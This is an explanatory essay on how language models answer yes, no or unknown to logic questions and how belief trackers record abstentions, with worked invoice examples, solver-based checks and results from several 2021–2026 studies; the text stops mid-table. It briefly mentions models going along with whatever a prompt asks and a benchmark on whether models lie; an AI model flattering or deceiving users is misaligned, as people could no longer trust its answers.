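# Yes, no or unknown: three-valued answers from language models and how belief tracking records an abstention

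## What does it mean for a model to answer yes, no or unknown?

A three-way question asks a language model, a program that replies to text with text, to judge a statement with YES, NO or UNKNOWN. Researchers use the format in tests of logical reasoning, where the available facts often leave a statement open and a forced yes or no would be a guess. Some also feed the answers into a belief tracker, a program that records a model's answers to many questions and checks whether they can all be true together. UNKNOWN is harder to interpret in this record than YES or NO, because it can mean either that the available facts don't settle the statement or that the model failed to work out the answer.

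### An invoice and a shipment

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Suppose a firm's file holds two premises that link three propositions, P, M and W:

- If the invoice was paid (P), the shipment left on Monday (M).
- If the shipment left on Monday (M), it arrived by Wednesday (W).

Someone now asks the model about P, M and W in turn. For the question about P, YES affirms P, NO affirms not-P, and UNKNOWN affirms neither. A literal is a proposition or its negation, so P and not-P are both literals.

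The correct answer depends on what the premises entail. Premises entail a proposition if it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels a proposition TRUE if the premises entail it, FALSE if they entail its negation, and UNKNOWN if they entail neither. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses the same definitions but calls the first two labels ENTAILED and CONTRADICTED. A proposition is underdetermined if the premises entail neither it nor its negation.

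With only three propositions, one can find the labels by listing cases. There are eight ways to make P, M and W true or false. The first premise rules out the two in which P is true and M false, and the second rules out the two in which M is true and W false. Four remain:

| P | M | W | Still possible once M is a known fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| false | true | true | yes |
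| false | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | no |

Each proposition is true in at least one of these situations and false in at least one other, so the correct answer to all three questions is UNKNOWN given the premises alone. If we add to the file the fact M, that the shipment left on Monday, only the top two situations remain possible. M and W are true in both, while P is true in one and false in the other.

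| Question | Premises alone | Premises and the fact M |
|---|---|---|
| P: was the invoice paid? | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN |
| M: did the shipment leave on Monday? | UNKNOWN | YES |
| W: did it arrive by Wednesday? | UNKNOWN | YES |

The tempting mistake is to answer YES to P as well, since payment would explain the Monday departure. But the premise only tells us what follows from payment. The firm may also ship on credit. (Had the new fact been not-W, all three answers would be NO: no arrival by Wednesday means no departure on Monday, and that in turn means no payment.)

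The premises can still settle other questions when three answers are UNKNOWN. For example, "If the invoice was paid, the shipment arrived by Wednesday" gets a YES from the premises alone, although they don't settle whether either part is true.

A set of statements is satisfiable if all of them can be true together. Any one row of the first table shows that the two premises are satisfiable. A solver is a program that searches for a situation in which all the statements are true or proves that none exists. Running it once on the premises with P and once on the premises with not-P is enough to determine the label. If both sets are satisfiable, the label is UNKNOWN. If only the set with P is satisfiable, the label is YES, and if only the set with not-P is satisfiable, it is NO. If neither set is satisfiable, the premises contradict each other and the labels are meaningless, so Huang and colleagues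 assume that the premises are consistent.

NO is a stronger answer in the three-way format than in ordinary talk, because it means that the premises rule the claim out. If a file leaves open whether an invoice was paid, a careful person could correctly say "no" when asked whether payment follows from the file. In the three-way format, the correct answer is UNKNOWN.

The format also involves an assumption about missing information. *Borderline vs. Unknown* (Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, 2014), which compares three-valued representations of imperfect information, distinguishes two such assumptions. Under the open-world assumption, a proposition that nobody has stated stays open, while under the closed-world assumption it counts as false. A clerk usually reads a payments ledger under the closed-world assumption and treats an unlisted invoice as unpaid. A model that read the firm's file this way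 would answer NO to P with or without the fact M, and by the entailment definitions it would be wrong both times.

### Questions about the world

Many questions come with no premises. In *BeliefBank*, an early belief tracker, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model about animals and plants, for instance whether a poodle is a dog. They stored each answer as a sentence, a label of "true" or "false", and a strength between 0 and 1, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The label "false" counted as belief in the sentence's negation. There was no third label, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no".

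Two labels are enough to describe the facts for a question like "Is a poodle a dog?", because a poodle either is a dog or isn't, whoever is asking. If a researcher also permits the answer UNKNOWN, that answer can only describe the answerer, since the poodle has no third state.

Ciucci and colleagues illustrate the point with a small table that classes four men as tall or not and as single or not. Paul's entry for "tall" reads "borderline", because his height falls in the range where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. George's entry for "single" reads "unknown", which describes the knowledge of whoever filled in the table rather than George himself. He is either single or not, so "George is single or not single" is true whatever the compiler knows. The three-way format has no label for borderline cases, so it suits propositions with sharp boundaries. *On Ignorance and Contradiction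 Considered as Truth-Values*, a critique of four-valued logic as a tool for reasoning with incomplete information, likewise argues that people confuse the truth-value of a proposition with the state of someone's information about it.

The wording of a question often doesn't show whether it is about what a text entails or about what is true. "Was the invoice paid?" can be about what the file entails. If the file doesn't settle that, UNKNOWN is correct, even if the money arrived last week and the model was given the bank statement elsewhere. If the question is about whether the invoice was in fact paid, the true answer is YES or NO, and UNKNOWN is at best an accurate report that the model cannot determine which.

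If a question is about given premises, a solver can check an answer of UNKNOWN once someone has translated the premises into logic. If the question is about the world, the answer key contains only YES and NO, so the marker has to judge whether the model knew the answer, which a solver cannot do.

### What an UNKNOWN can report

Suppose the model has both premises and the fact M, and answers UNKNOWN to P and to W. The answer to P is correct because the premises settle nothing about payment, but the answer to W is wrong because W follows from M in one step. The model may have missed that step or been unsure of the result. Huang and colleagues call the first case "genuine underspecification" and the second an "epistemic UNKNOWN", which comes from uncertainty, instability or conservative behaviour even though the premises entail the statement or its negation. On a world question, the second case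 usually occurs because the model lacks the relevant fact.

A third possibility is that the model is declining to answer yes or no, for reasons unrelated to the premises or its knowledge. If its developers trained it to avoid commenting on customers' payments, it might return UNKNOWN to P even with a receipt in the file.

The three cases differ in what would change the answer. Only a further premise can properly turn the UNKNOWN about P into a YES or a NO. Better reasoning would correct the UNKNOWN about W without any new information. The refusal depends on the model's instructions or training.

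Researchers who study abstention, meaning any response that declines to give a definite answer, have arrived at a similar division. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, look at the decision to abstain from three sides:

- The query may be ambiguous, lack the context it needs, or concern something that no human or model could know.
- The model may have too little confidence in its own answer.
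- Human values may count against answering, for example where a reply would compromise someone's safety or privacy.

Their category for the query is broader than underdetermination because it also includes badly worded questions. Otherwise, it closely matches the invoice cases.

Their formal scheme also shows how the reason for an abstention gets lost. It scores a query and a candidate answer from 0 to 1 on answerability, confidence and fit with human values, and the system should abstain completely if any score is zero. The output is a single number for the degree of abstention. A reader can't tell from that number which score caused it, just as a reader can't tell from a bare UNKNOWN why the model abstained.

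Some evaluations merge the cases on purpose. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they should not answer directly, uses a second language model to judge the responses. The judge is told to count a response as appropriate abstention if the model recognises that the answer "is unknown or is out of scope of its knowledge". Merging the cases is reasonable when the aim is to see whether a model holds back at all, but not when the reader wants to treat UNKNOWN as a statement about the premises. On logic tests, models do return UNKNOWN to questions that the premises decide.

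### What a tracker means by "belief"

A belief tracker records the proposition after a YES, its negation after a NO, and nothing after an UNKNOWN. The recorded proposition or negation is a commitment, which binds the model. The belief state consists of the premises and all commitments so far. In the example, the belief state after a YES to M holds the two premises and M.

"Commitment" is a more exact word than "belief" here. Walton and Johnson (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on the philosopher Charles Hamblin, describe his model of dialogue, in which each party has a set of commitments that grows and shrinks as the parties speak. A commitment is a proposition that someone has gone on record as accepting. They contrast this with models built on beliefs and desires, which are private to the person who has them. A tracker's "beliefs" are commitments in Hamblin's sense.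 Kassner and colleagues are similarly cautious when they write that a system can "(appear to) believe" a proposition if it gives answers consistent with it.

The record also contains less than a belief set in formal logic. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008), in *Compositional Belief Update*, explain that the classical theory of belief revision treats a knowledge base as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. Such a set would contain W if it contained M and the premises. A tracker's record contains M but not W, even though W follows from the record, because nobody has yet asked the model about W. The model may still get W wrong when asked.

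Whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense is disputed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, acknowledges the dispute and reports that larger models more often pass checks for consistent answers to related questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the question as one of prediction. They asked models for 16 different judgements or decisions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From some of the responses they inferred a single number per case, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. The predictions ordered these withheld responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, and were much worse for weaker models.

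A tracker needs only the model's answers, so it can run without this result, but the result affects how useful the record is. If a model's replies had nothing in common from one phrasing to the next, an entry in the record would be a poor guide to anything the model did afterwards. This seems much less of a concern for the stronger models, at least in those three settings.

### Why track answers across questions

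People usually ask more than one question about the same file. In clinical workups and legal case analysis, the examples Salla and colleagues give, each question builds on the last. Answers that are each consistent with the file can then contradict one another. Suppose the model has only the two premises and answers YES to P and NO to W. Each answer is consistent with the premises, since P is true in some possible situation and W is false in another, but no possible situation has both P true and W false. Checking the answers one at a time against the file would miss the contradiction, while a solver run on the whole belief state finds it.

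Such clashes are common. In the main comparison by Salla and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 answered each question separately. It gave the correct label 80 per cent of the time, but its answers could all be true together with the premises in only 56 per cent of the question sets. Ordinary mistakes alone may explain this. The sets average about five questions, and if errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all five right only about a third of the time.

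A clash between answers also helps locate errors. The model that Kassner and colleagues used answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills. It changed its answer to "no" when they included in the prompt its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

An absence of clashes proves much less, because answers can be consistent and still wrong. Given only the two premises, the correct label for P, M and W is UNKNOWN, so a model that answers YES to all three is wrong each time. Its belief state is still satisfiable, because the invoice could have been paid and everything could have gone to plan.

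## How is an unknown answer recorded in a set of beliefs?

The simplest way to record an UNKNOWN is to write nothing down. This policy is the no-literal rule.

### The rule and why it is safe

Write χ (the Greek letter chi) for the proposition that a question asks about, and ¬χ for its negation. In the tracker that Salla and colleagues built, YES adds χ to the belief state, NO adds ¬χ, and UNKNOWN adds neither. After t questions the belief state is the conjunction

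B(t) = premises ∧ ψ(1) ∧ … ∧ ψ(t),

where ∧ means "and" and ψ(i) is the commitment from the i-th answer. An UNKNOWN contributes no commitment, so B(t) is then the same as B(t−1).

Replacing a literal by nothing never turns a satisfiable state unsatisfiable:

1. If the state is satisfiable, some situation makes every statement in it true.
2. The same situation makes every statement true that remains after we delete one, so the smaller state is satisfiable too.

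The argument covers only deletion. Changing a YES to a NO replaces a literal with its opposite. That opposite is false in the situation from line 1, and there may be no other situation that works. Changing the latest answer to UNKNOWN always removes a contradiction that this answer caused. Salla and colleagues include this change among their repairs.

### One wrong UNKNOWN, five treatments

Suppose the firm's file holds the two premises, P → M and M → W (the arrow means "if … then"), together with the fact M. The model answers YES to M and, wrongly, UNKNOWN to W. The next step depends on how the tracker handles the UNKNOWN.

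| Treatment | What the tracker records for W | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-literal rule | nothing | satisfiable, although W follows |
| Closed-world reading | ¬W | contradiction |
| Claim of underdetermination | "the premises settle W neither way" | the claim is false |
| Strong Kleene logic | W has the value "unknown" | the premise M → W becomes "unknown" as well |
| Separate verdicts | one verdict for W and one against it | depends on the two verdicts |

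Under the no-literal rule, the solver returns "satisfiable" and the mistake goes undetected. W still follows from the record, although the model did not affirm it when asked.

The closed-world reading turns the UNKNOWN into ¬W, which contradicts M and M → W and so exposes a real error. But the same reading turns a correct UNKNOWN to P into ¬P, the claim that the invoice wasn't paid, and the solver detects no contradiction because ¬P is consistent with the file. The reading can also make correct answers contradict the premises. If a file says only that a parcel is in Leeds or in York, UNKNOWN is correct for each city, but the closed-world reading records that the parcel is in neither. The result also depends on how the question is worded. If the question had been "Did the shipment fail to arrive by Wednesday?", the tracker would have turned the UNKNOWN into W.

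The question of what an absent statement means also arises in logic programming. In *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming*, Denecker, Lierler and colleagues (2019) discuss a method of solving problems by writing logical rules, where each solution is a list called an answer set. On the original reading, an answer set lists the literals that an agent believes, and "not W" in a rule means that the agent does not know W. They defend another reading for search problems, such as colouring a network so that linked nodes differ in colour. On this reading, an answer set describes a possible state of the world. Every proposition is either true or false in such a state, so any proposition missing from the list is false. A tracker that follows the no-literal rule needs the original reading, on which a missing W means only that the model hasn't affirmed W.

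A belief tracker can also record UNKNOWN as a claim that W is underdetermined. This is the answer's official meaning in the three-way format, and a solver can check the claim. For questions about given premises, this check flags every incorrect UNKNOWN and no correct ones.

Recording UNKNOWN as a claim of underdetermination has two drawbacks, though. First, the claim can be false, so replacing a YES with an UNKNOWN is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Second, the claim can go out of date. "W is underdetermined" was true when the file held only the two rules, and it became false when someone added M. A conclusion that follows from the premises, by contrast, still follows when more are added. A tracker that stored claims of underdetermination would therefore have to recheck all of them after each new premise. Salla and colleagues allow such an entry, written Undetermined(χ), for analysis only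 and keep it out of the satisfiability check.

Strong Kleene logic, a three-valued logic named after the logician Stephen Kleene, gives the proposition itself a third truth value. Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, use it to plan the movements of machines. If a partly completed path has neither fulfilled nor violated an instruction, the instruction has the value "unknown". The values have an order, with false lowest, unknown in the middle and true highest:

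- "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is.
- "If A then B" has the same value as "not-A or B".

With M true and W unknown, "not-M" is false. M → W takes the higher of the values of "not-M" and W, so it is unknown even though the file states it. If we required every premise to be true, W would have to be true as well, because M → W has the same value as W when M is true. The UNKNOWN would then contradict the file.

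No other truth table would solve the problem. In the file with only the two rules, UNKNOWN is correct for both P and W. The premises entail "if P then W" but leave "if W then P" open, so the correct answers are YES for the first and UNKNOWN for the second. A truth table has to give both the same value, because both are conditionals with two unknown parts. UNKNOWN in the three-way format depends on what the premises entail, which can't be calculated from the values of a sentence's parts.

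### Separate verdicts for and against

The fifth treatment goes back to the logician Nuel Belnap, who in the 1970s described how a computer might reason from incomplete or inconsistent information. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the source of that information. They ask the model in one prompt whether it can verify a statement, and in a separate prompt whether it can refute it. The statement counts as true if the model can only verify it, false if the model can only refute it, a "glut" if it can do both, and a "gap" if it can do neither.

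For example, their model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492. It didn't verify the date because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had been there earlier, and it didn't refute it because the date is right from the perspective of European exploration. The system takes a majority vote over repeated samples and stores the verdicts so that they can't change halfway through a proof. It uses another value for replies that contain neither required phrase, for instance because a call timed out.

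In the invoice example, the UNKNOWN to W might become a gap. Allen and colleagues' reasoner would still derive W from M and M → W, then ask the model about it. A gap would leave W derived but unconfirmed, while a refutation from the model would produce a glut. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so one contradiction makes the whole record useless for drawing conclusions. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which this doesn't happen. They tried it on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which the system derived another 712. The model's verdicts produced 92 gluts, including derived statements that opioids are not addictive, and the whole set remained satisfiable in their logic.

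They also tested whether the two verdicts are more reliable than a single true-or-false judgement. They drew 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Three large models and three smaller ones judged the pairs, and a glut or a gap counted as an abstention. The scores below are macro-F1, an average over the labels "true" and "false" that is high when verdicts are mostly correct and most cases of each label are found. Coverage is the share of pairs that received a definite verdict.

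| Pairs and models | Macro-F1, single verdict | Macro-F1, two verdicts | Coverage, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 0.589 |
| GPQA, smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 0.504 |
| SimpleQA, large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 0.584 |
| SimpleQA, smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 0.499 |

With two verdicts instead of one, macro-F1 rose by 0.062 on average and coverage (the share of pairs answered) fell by 0.456. The two macro-F1 scores cover different pairs, however, because the single verdict always gave an answer while the two-verdict score leaves out the abstentions, and skipping difficult pairs would raise any method's score. If we read macro-F1 as a rough accuracy, a large model with a single verdict gets about 63 of 100 GPQA pairs right and 37 wrong. With two verdicts it gets about 41 right and 18 wrong, and it skips 41. If both methods do equally well on the pairs that both answer,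 the single verdict was right on about 22 of the 41 skipped pairs, which is close to chance, so the abstentions seem to be in sensible places. But the single-verdict baseline had no way to abstain. If it had skipped the 40 per cent of pairs it was least confident about, it might have done as well with less computation, since the two verdicts took about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and nearly three times as long.

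Recording only UNKNOWN would have hidden whether a model abstained because it had endorsed both sides (a glut) or neither (a gap). Gluts made up about 30 per cent of the results for both sizes of model, while gaps made up about 11 per cent for the large models and 20 per cent for the smaller ones. The model families differed even more. In one set of SimpleQA runs, the GPT models produced gluts 59 per cent of the time and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced 20 per cent gluts and 30 per cent gaps.

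Allen and colleagues interpret a glut as contradictory knowledge inside the model, which rewording the statement cannot resolve. This seems too strong, because a model that tends to go along with whatever the prompt asks would answer "verified" to the first prompt and "refuted" to the second without holding any contradictory information. All six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and smaller models from the same families) date from 2024 or early 2025, so the proportions may be quite different for current models.

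### What the no-literal rule leaves out

A closure failure occurs when a model doesn't affirm something that follows from its other answers and the premises. An example is answering YES to M and UNKNOWN to W when W follows from M and the premises. The satisfiability check can't detect this failure because an UNKNOWN answer adds nothing to the record.

A tracker can check for closure failures separately. After the model answers UNKNOWN to W, the tracker runs the solver on the belief state twice, once with W added and once with ¬W added, just as one does with the premises to find the correct label. If only one of the two sets is satisfiable, the model should have affirmed the literal added to that set.

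The closure check shows that something is wrong but not which answer is wrong. If the file contains M, the mistake is the UNKNOWN to W. If the file holds only the two rules, the YES to M was a guess that the premises don't support, and UNKNOWN is the correct label for W even though the check still flags it. Repeating the test on the premises without the model's commitments distinguishes the two cases.

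Full closure is a very demanding standard, because nobody affirms everything that follows from what they have said. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, quotes a milder standard from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose model of dialogue records each party's commitments. Hamblin holds that a speaker is committed to what he says, what he agrees to, and anything that "clearly follows" from these. A consequence that needs a long proof presumably wouldn't count, but W follows from M in a single step, so under this standard the model is committed to W whatever it answers when asked about it.

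The rule can also lose information that lies between two propositions. Suppose a model answers UNKNOWN to "Did the northern depot send the parcel?" (A) and to "Did the southern depot send it?" (B), but it would say YES if asked whether at least one of them did. There are four ways to make A and B true or false, and "A or B" excludes exactly one of them, the case where both are false. A list of literals about A and B can't do this:

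- The empty list excludes no case.
- A list with one literal, such as A, excludes two.
- A list with two or more literals excludes at least three.

A tracker that stores only literals has to record either too little or too much. It can avoid this by also storing small formulas such as "A or B" as commitments, as Salla and colleagues' tracker does, but this helps only if someone asks the combined question. If the model is asked about A and B separately and answers UNKNOWN to both, the tracker still records nothing.

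Hamblin's dialogue games distinguish non-commitment to "P or Q" from non-commitment to P and to Q separately. According to the philosopher Jan Albert van Laar, Hamblin's rule lets a player who is asked "P or Q?" assert P, assert Q, deny "P or Q" as a whole, or express non-commitment to it. A model that is sure the parcel came from depot A or depot B, but not sure which, should decline "A sent it" and "B sent it", but it shouldn't decline "A or B sent it".

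### From YES to UNKNOWN on the same question

A model may answer YES to W and later, perhaps after someone rewords the question, answer UNKNOWN. Under the no-literal rule, the second answer adds nothing to the set of beliefs, so W stays in it. If the model then answers NO, the solver reports a contradiction with a claim the model had already dropped.

The tracker therefore also needs a retraction rule. When the answer is UNKNOWN, the tracker deletes any literal it had recorded for the same question. By the two-line proof, such a deletion can't make a satisfiable state unsatisfiable. If there is no earlier answer, the rule has no effect.

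Dialogue games have long had a move that either retracts a commitment or reports that the speaker doesn't hold it, depending on what is already in the speaker's set of commitments. *Fallacies* (Hamblin, 1970) devotes a chapter to "formal dialectic", the study of such games. In Hamblin's main example, as Walton describes it, two players called White and Black take turns. Asserting A adds A to the speaker's commitments. Saying "No commitment A" removes A if the speaker held it, and otherwise only makes clear that he doesn't hold it.

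*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar rule for debates between people and language models. The program sorts each sentence of a debate into one of six moves and updates the speaker's commitments. A speaker asked about a proposition can claim it, claim its negation, or retract it, which removes it from the commitments. These options match YES, NO and UNKNOWN quite closely, except that the third is a retraction rather than silence. The program also uses a language model to judge whether two differently worded commitments mean the same thing. A belief tracker would need something similar, since an UNKNOWN can only delete the old entry if the tracker matches both answers to the same proposition.

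Deleting an entry doesn't always end the model's commitment to it. Suppose the file holds only the two rules, and the model has answered YES to M and YES to W. It now answers UNKNOWN to W, and the tracker deletes W. But M is still in the record and W follows from M, so the model is still committed to the statement it withdrew.

The theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 has a stronger operation called contraction, which applies to belief sets that already contain all their consequences. To contract such a set by W, one finds the largest subsets that don't entail W, selects the preferred ones, and keeps what they have in common. The result must not entail W (unless W is a truth of logic, which every set entails), so at least one other belief usually has to be removed too. In the example, either M or the rule M → W must be removed.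 Since a tracker treats the premises as fixed, it would have to remove M.

Hamblin's move is much weaker, because a player can say "No commitment W" and stay committed to both M and M → W. By Hamblin's definition, the player would then still be committed to W, since it follows from the other two. His game has a move for asking a player who is committed to both A and not-A to resolve the contradiction, but it doesn't apply here because the conflict is between a retraction and a consequence of the player's other commitments.

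The original theory of contraction also requires that adding W back to the contracted set restore everything that was lost, a requirement known as recovery. Since M was lost, the contracted set has to contain "if the shipment arrived by Wednesday, it left on Monday", even though nothing in the file supports this conditional. A renewed YES to W would then bring M back. Recovery is controversial among logicians for reasons of this kind. A tracker that simply crosses out entries doesn't satisfy it, which seems to be an advantage in this case.

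The better operation depends on how far one trusts the UNKNOWN. Contraction assumes it is correct and revises other answers to fit. If the model had failed to infer W, and M was a well-supported answer, the tracker would discard M because of a mistake about W. Deletion with a closure check seems safer because it shows the conflict without deciding which answer to give up. Salla and colleagues cite belief revision theory as the inspiration for their repairs, but their tracker retracts earlier commitments only when the solver finds a contradiction. An UNKNOWN never causes a contradiction, so it would never trigger a retraction.

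### Is suspending judgement the same as not believing?

Under the no-literal rule, the belief state is the same whether the model answered a question with UNKNOWN or was never asked it. Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether suspending judgement about a proposition p is just believing neither p nor not-p. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgement requires an attitude of its own, giving counterexamples to increasingly careful attempts to explain it without one.

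She first argues that someone can lack both beliefs without having suspended judgement. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it. Before reading her example, most of her readers hadn't suspended judgement about whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967 either.

A person can consider a question and form no belief about the answer without being agnostic. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One quickly sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgement. The other has only begun to think when his plumber calls, and he drops the question. Only the first is agnostic. Resisting both beliefs isn't enough either, because someone who is terrified of spiders may refuse to believe anything about spiders' eyesight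 just to avoid thinking about them.

The most careful attempt requires that the person lack both beliefs for reasons to do with evidence or knowledge. Friedman objects with the case of someone who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether they exist. NASA then announces a test that could settle the matter but has no results yet. His reason is gone, but he hasn't changed his mind and is still agnostic. So, she argues, the reason can't be part of his agnosticism. The real agnostics in all these cases share an attitude that represents their indecision. It could be a familiar one, such as the belief that one doesn't know which answer is true, or a separate kind of attitude. An agnostic may lean towards one answer, so the attitude isn't the same as a degree of belief of one half.

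Friedman's cases have rough counterparts in language models. Nobody may have asked the model the question, the response may have broken off before the answer, the model may have refused the topic, or it may have examined the premises and answered UNKNOWN. The belief state looks the same after all four, so someone reading the record cannot tell which one happened. This is a problem whether or not language models have attitudes in Friedman's sense. The system of Allen and colleagues records only one of these differences, using an extra value to separate a failed response from a gap.

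A defender of the simpler view could object that the man with the plumber never finished considering the question. On this view, someone who thinks a question through and finds that he can't answer it has suspended judgement, and no further attitude is needed. This handles the plumber case well, but it does less well with another of Friedman's cases, in which a person considered the question years ago and has since forgotten where he stood. To deny that this person is suspending judgement, the defender has to say that the outcome of the thinking must somehow persist, and a persisting outcome begins to look like an attitude.

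*Friedman on suspended judgment* accepts that suspending judgement takes more than non-belief, but explains the rest using the familiar attitudes of belief and intention. On this account, a person suspends judgement about p if she neither believes nor disbelieves p, believes that she neither believes nor disbelieves it, and intends to judge that p or that not-p. The intention looks like the weak point, because someone who thinks that nobody could ever find out whether God exists may have no plan to settle the question, and we would still call her agnostic.

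Other philosophers doubt that suspension belongs with belief and disbelief. *Suspension as a mood* compares the three and tentatively concludes that it doesn't. Flamini (2024) argues that suspension is a mental act compatible with belief, so a person could suspend judgement about p and still believe p. If an UNKNOWN worked like that, deleting an earlier YES would misrepresent what the model believes. Deleting it would still be right in a record of the model's commitments, because the model has publicly withdrawn the claim.

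McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, notes that epistemologists usually think neutrality requires more than lacking belief and disbelief, since rocks also lack both. A tracker can record this distinction without giving UNKNOWN a literal by keeping a separate status for each question (not asked, YES, NO, UNKNOWN, or no usable answer) and passing only the literals from YES and NO answers to the solver. The two-line proof then still holds. A later UNKNOWN can cancel an earlier YES, and the statuses can be used to identify which questions to test for closure.

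## Does allowing unknown make a model more consistent, or only less committed?

A model that answers UNKNOWN more often has fewer chances to contradict itself, because the tracker records less. That alone would raise its consistency score, so a higher score doesn't show whether UNKNOWN mainly replaces bad answers or replaces good and bad ones alike.

### Why forced answers clash

Suppose the firm's file contains only the two premises, P → M and M → W. UNKNOWN is the correct answer to all three questions, so a model that has to answer yes or no must guess each time. Four of the eight possible answer patterns contradict the premises because they have a YES before a NO in the order P, M, W.

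If the model may also answer UNKNOWN, there are 27 patterns, and 20 of them are satisfiable:

| Definite answers | Patterns | Satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

Allowing unknown raises the share of satisfiable answer patterns from 50 to 74 per cent, but only because the list now includes patterns with fewer definite answers. Patterns with three definite answers are unsatisfiable as often as before.

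A model can guess without ever contradicting itself if it imagines one possible course of events and answers every question from it. If it makes each guess separately, its answers can contradict each other.

Longer chains make this much worse. Take n propositions in a row, each implying the next, and a model that knows nothing about them. With probability q it gives a definite answer to a question, YES or NO with equal chance, and otherwise it answers UNKNOWN. The probability that its answers are consistent with the chain is

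(1 − q/2)^n + n(q/2)(1 − q/2)^(n−1).

The derivation has three steps:

1. The answers are consistent if no YES comes before a NO. Leaving out the UNKNOWNs, they must therefore read NO, NO, …, YES, YES, with at most one switch.
2. With k definite answers, there are k + 1 consistent patterns out of 2^k equally likely ones. The chance of consistency is (k + 1)/2^k, which is also the chance that k tosses of a fair coin give at most one head (one sequence has no heads, and k sequences have exactly one).
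3. So we can imagine a coin toss for each definite answer and ask how likely it is that at most one head turns up. Each question produces a definite answer and a head with probability q/2. The first term of the formula is the chance that none of the n questions does so, and the second is the chance that exactly one does.

For a chain of ten propositions, the formula gives these values:

| q | Definite answers on average | Chance of consistency |
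|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The model has no knowledge of the answers in any of these rows, and in the last row its record is empty. Among pairs of questions that both received a definite answer, a quarter clash whatever the value of q, so allowing unknown does not improve the answers that remain.

The table gives a baseline, although real models don't answer by coin toss and their errors often favour one answer. A model that answers three in ten questions on such chains and is consistent 54 per cent of the time has done no better than chance.

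### Weights instead of a third answer

Early belief trackers had only two labels and resolved contradictions by changing some of the model's answers. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues choose which answers to change using the strength of each answer and the weights of rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Changing an answer adds a penalty equal to its strength, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty.

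Suppose the model answers YES to M with strength 0.9 and NO to W with strength 0.6, and the rule M → W has weight 1. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.9 for changing M and 0.6 for changing W, so the solver changes W to YES.

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 simple sentences about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules drawn from public databases of common knowledge. Macaw, the question-answering model, answered yes too often. It answered yes to about 98 per cent of the true sentences, but only about 54 per cent of its yes answers were correct. The raw answers had an F1 score, which combines these two rates, of 69.3. The solver raised it to 85.8, and it reached 86.6 when the prompts for new questions also included relevant earlier answers. With the solver, the stored answers satisfied about 95 per cent of the rules that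 applied to them.

Macaw had said that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Denying that it is a plant would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver correctly gave up "vertebrate". But it also changed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat", because rats catch mice and have tails, and several such weak hints together outweighed the right answer.

A two-valued tracker can also be consistent in an uninformative way. If it labels every sentence false, nothing is a dog, so nothing needs a tail and no rule is broken. To discourage this solution, Kassner and colleagues added backward rules such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …". But labelling everything false satisfies these rules too, since nothing then has a tail. The penalty for overturning each of the model's YES answers seems to be what discourages that solution.

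BeliefBank needed people to supply its rules. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system, REFLEX, that gets its rules from the model. REFLEX turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, asks the model for reasons that would imply the statement, and then asks for reasons behind those reasons. It also adds the negation of each statement. The model judges every statement true or false with a confidence score, and a MaxSAT solver again looks for the repair with the lowest total penalty. A single question produces more than 350 statements on average.

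One example asks whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The model affirmed both, with more confidence in spiders, and it also affirmed that spiders do *not* give live birth. The solver withdrew the claim that they do, which left the correct answer. Over three sets of questions, REFLEX made the answers much more consistent but hardly changed how many were right:

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
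|---|---|---|---|---|
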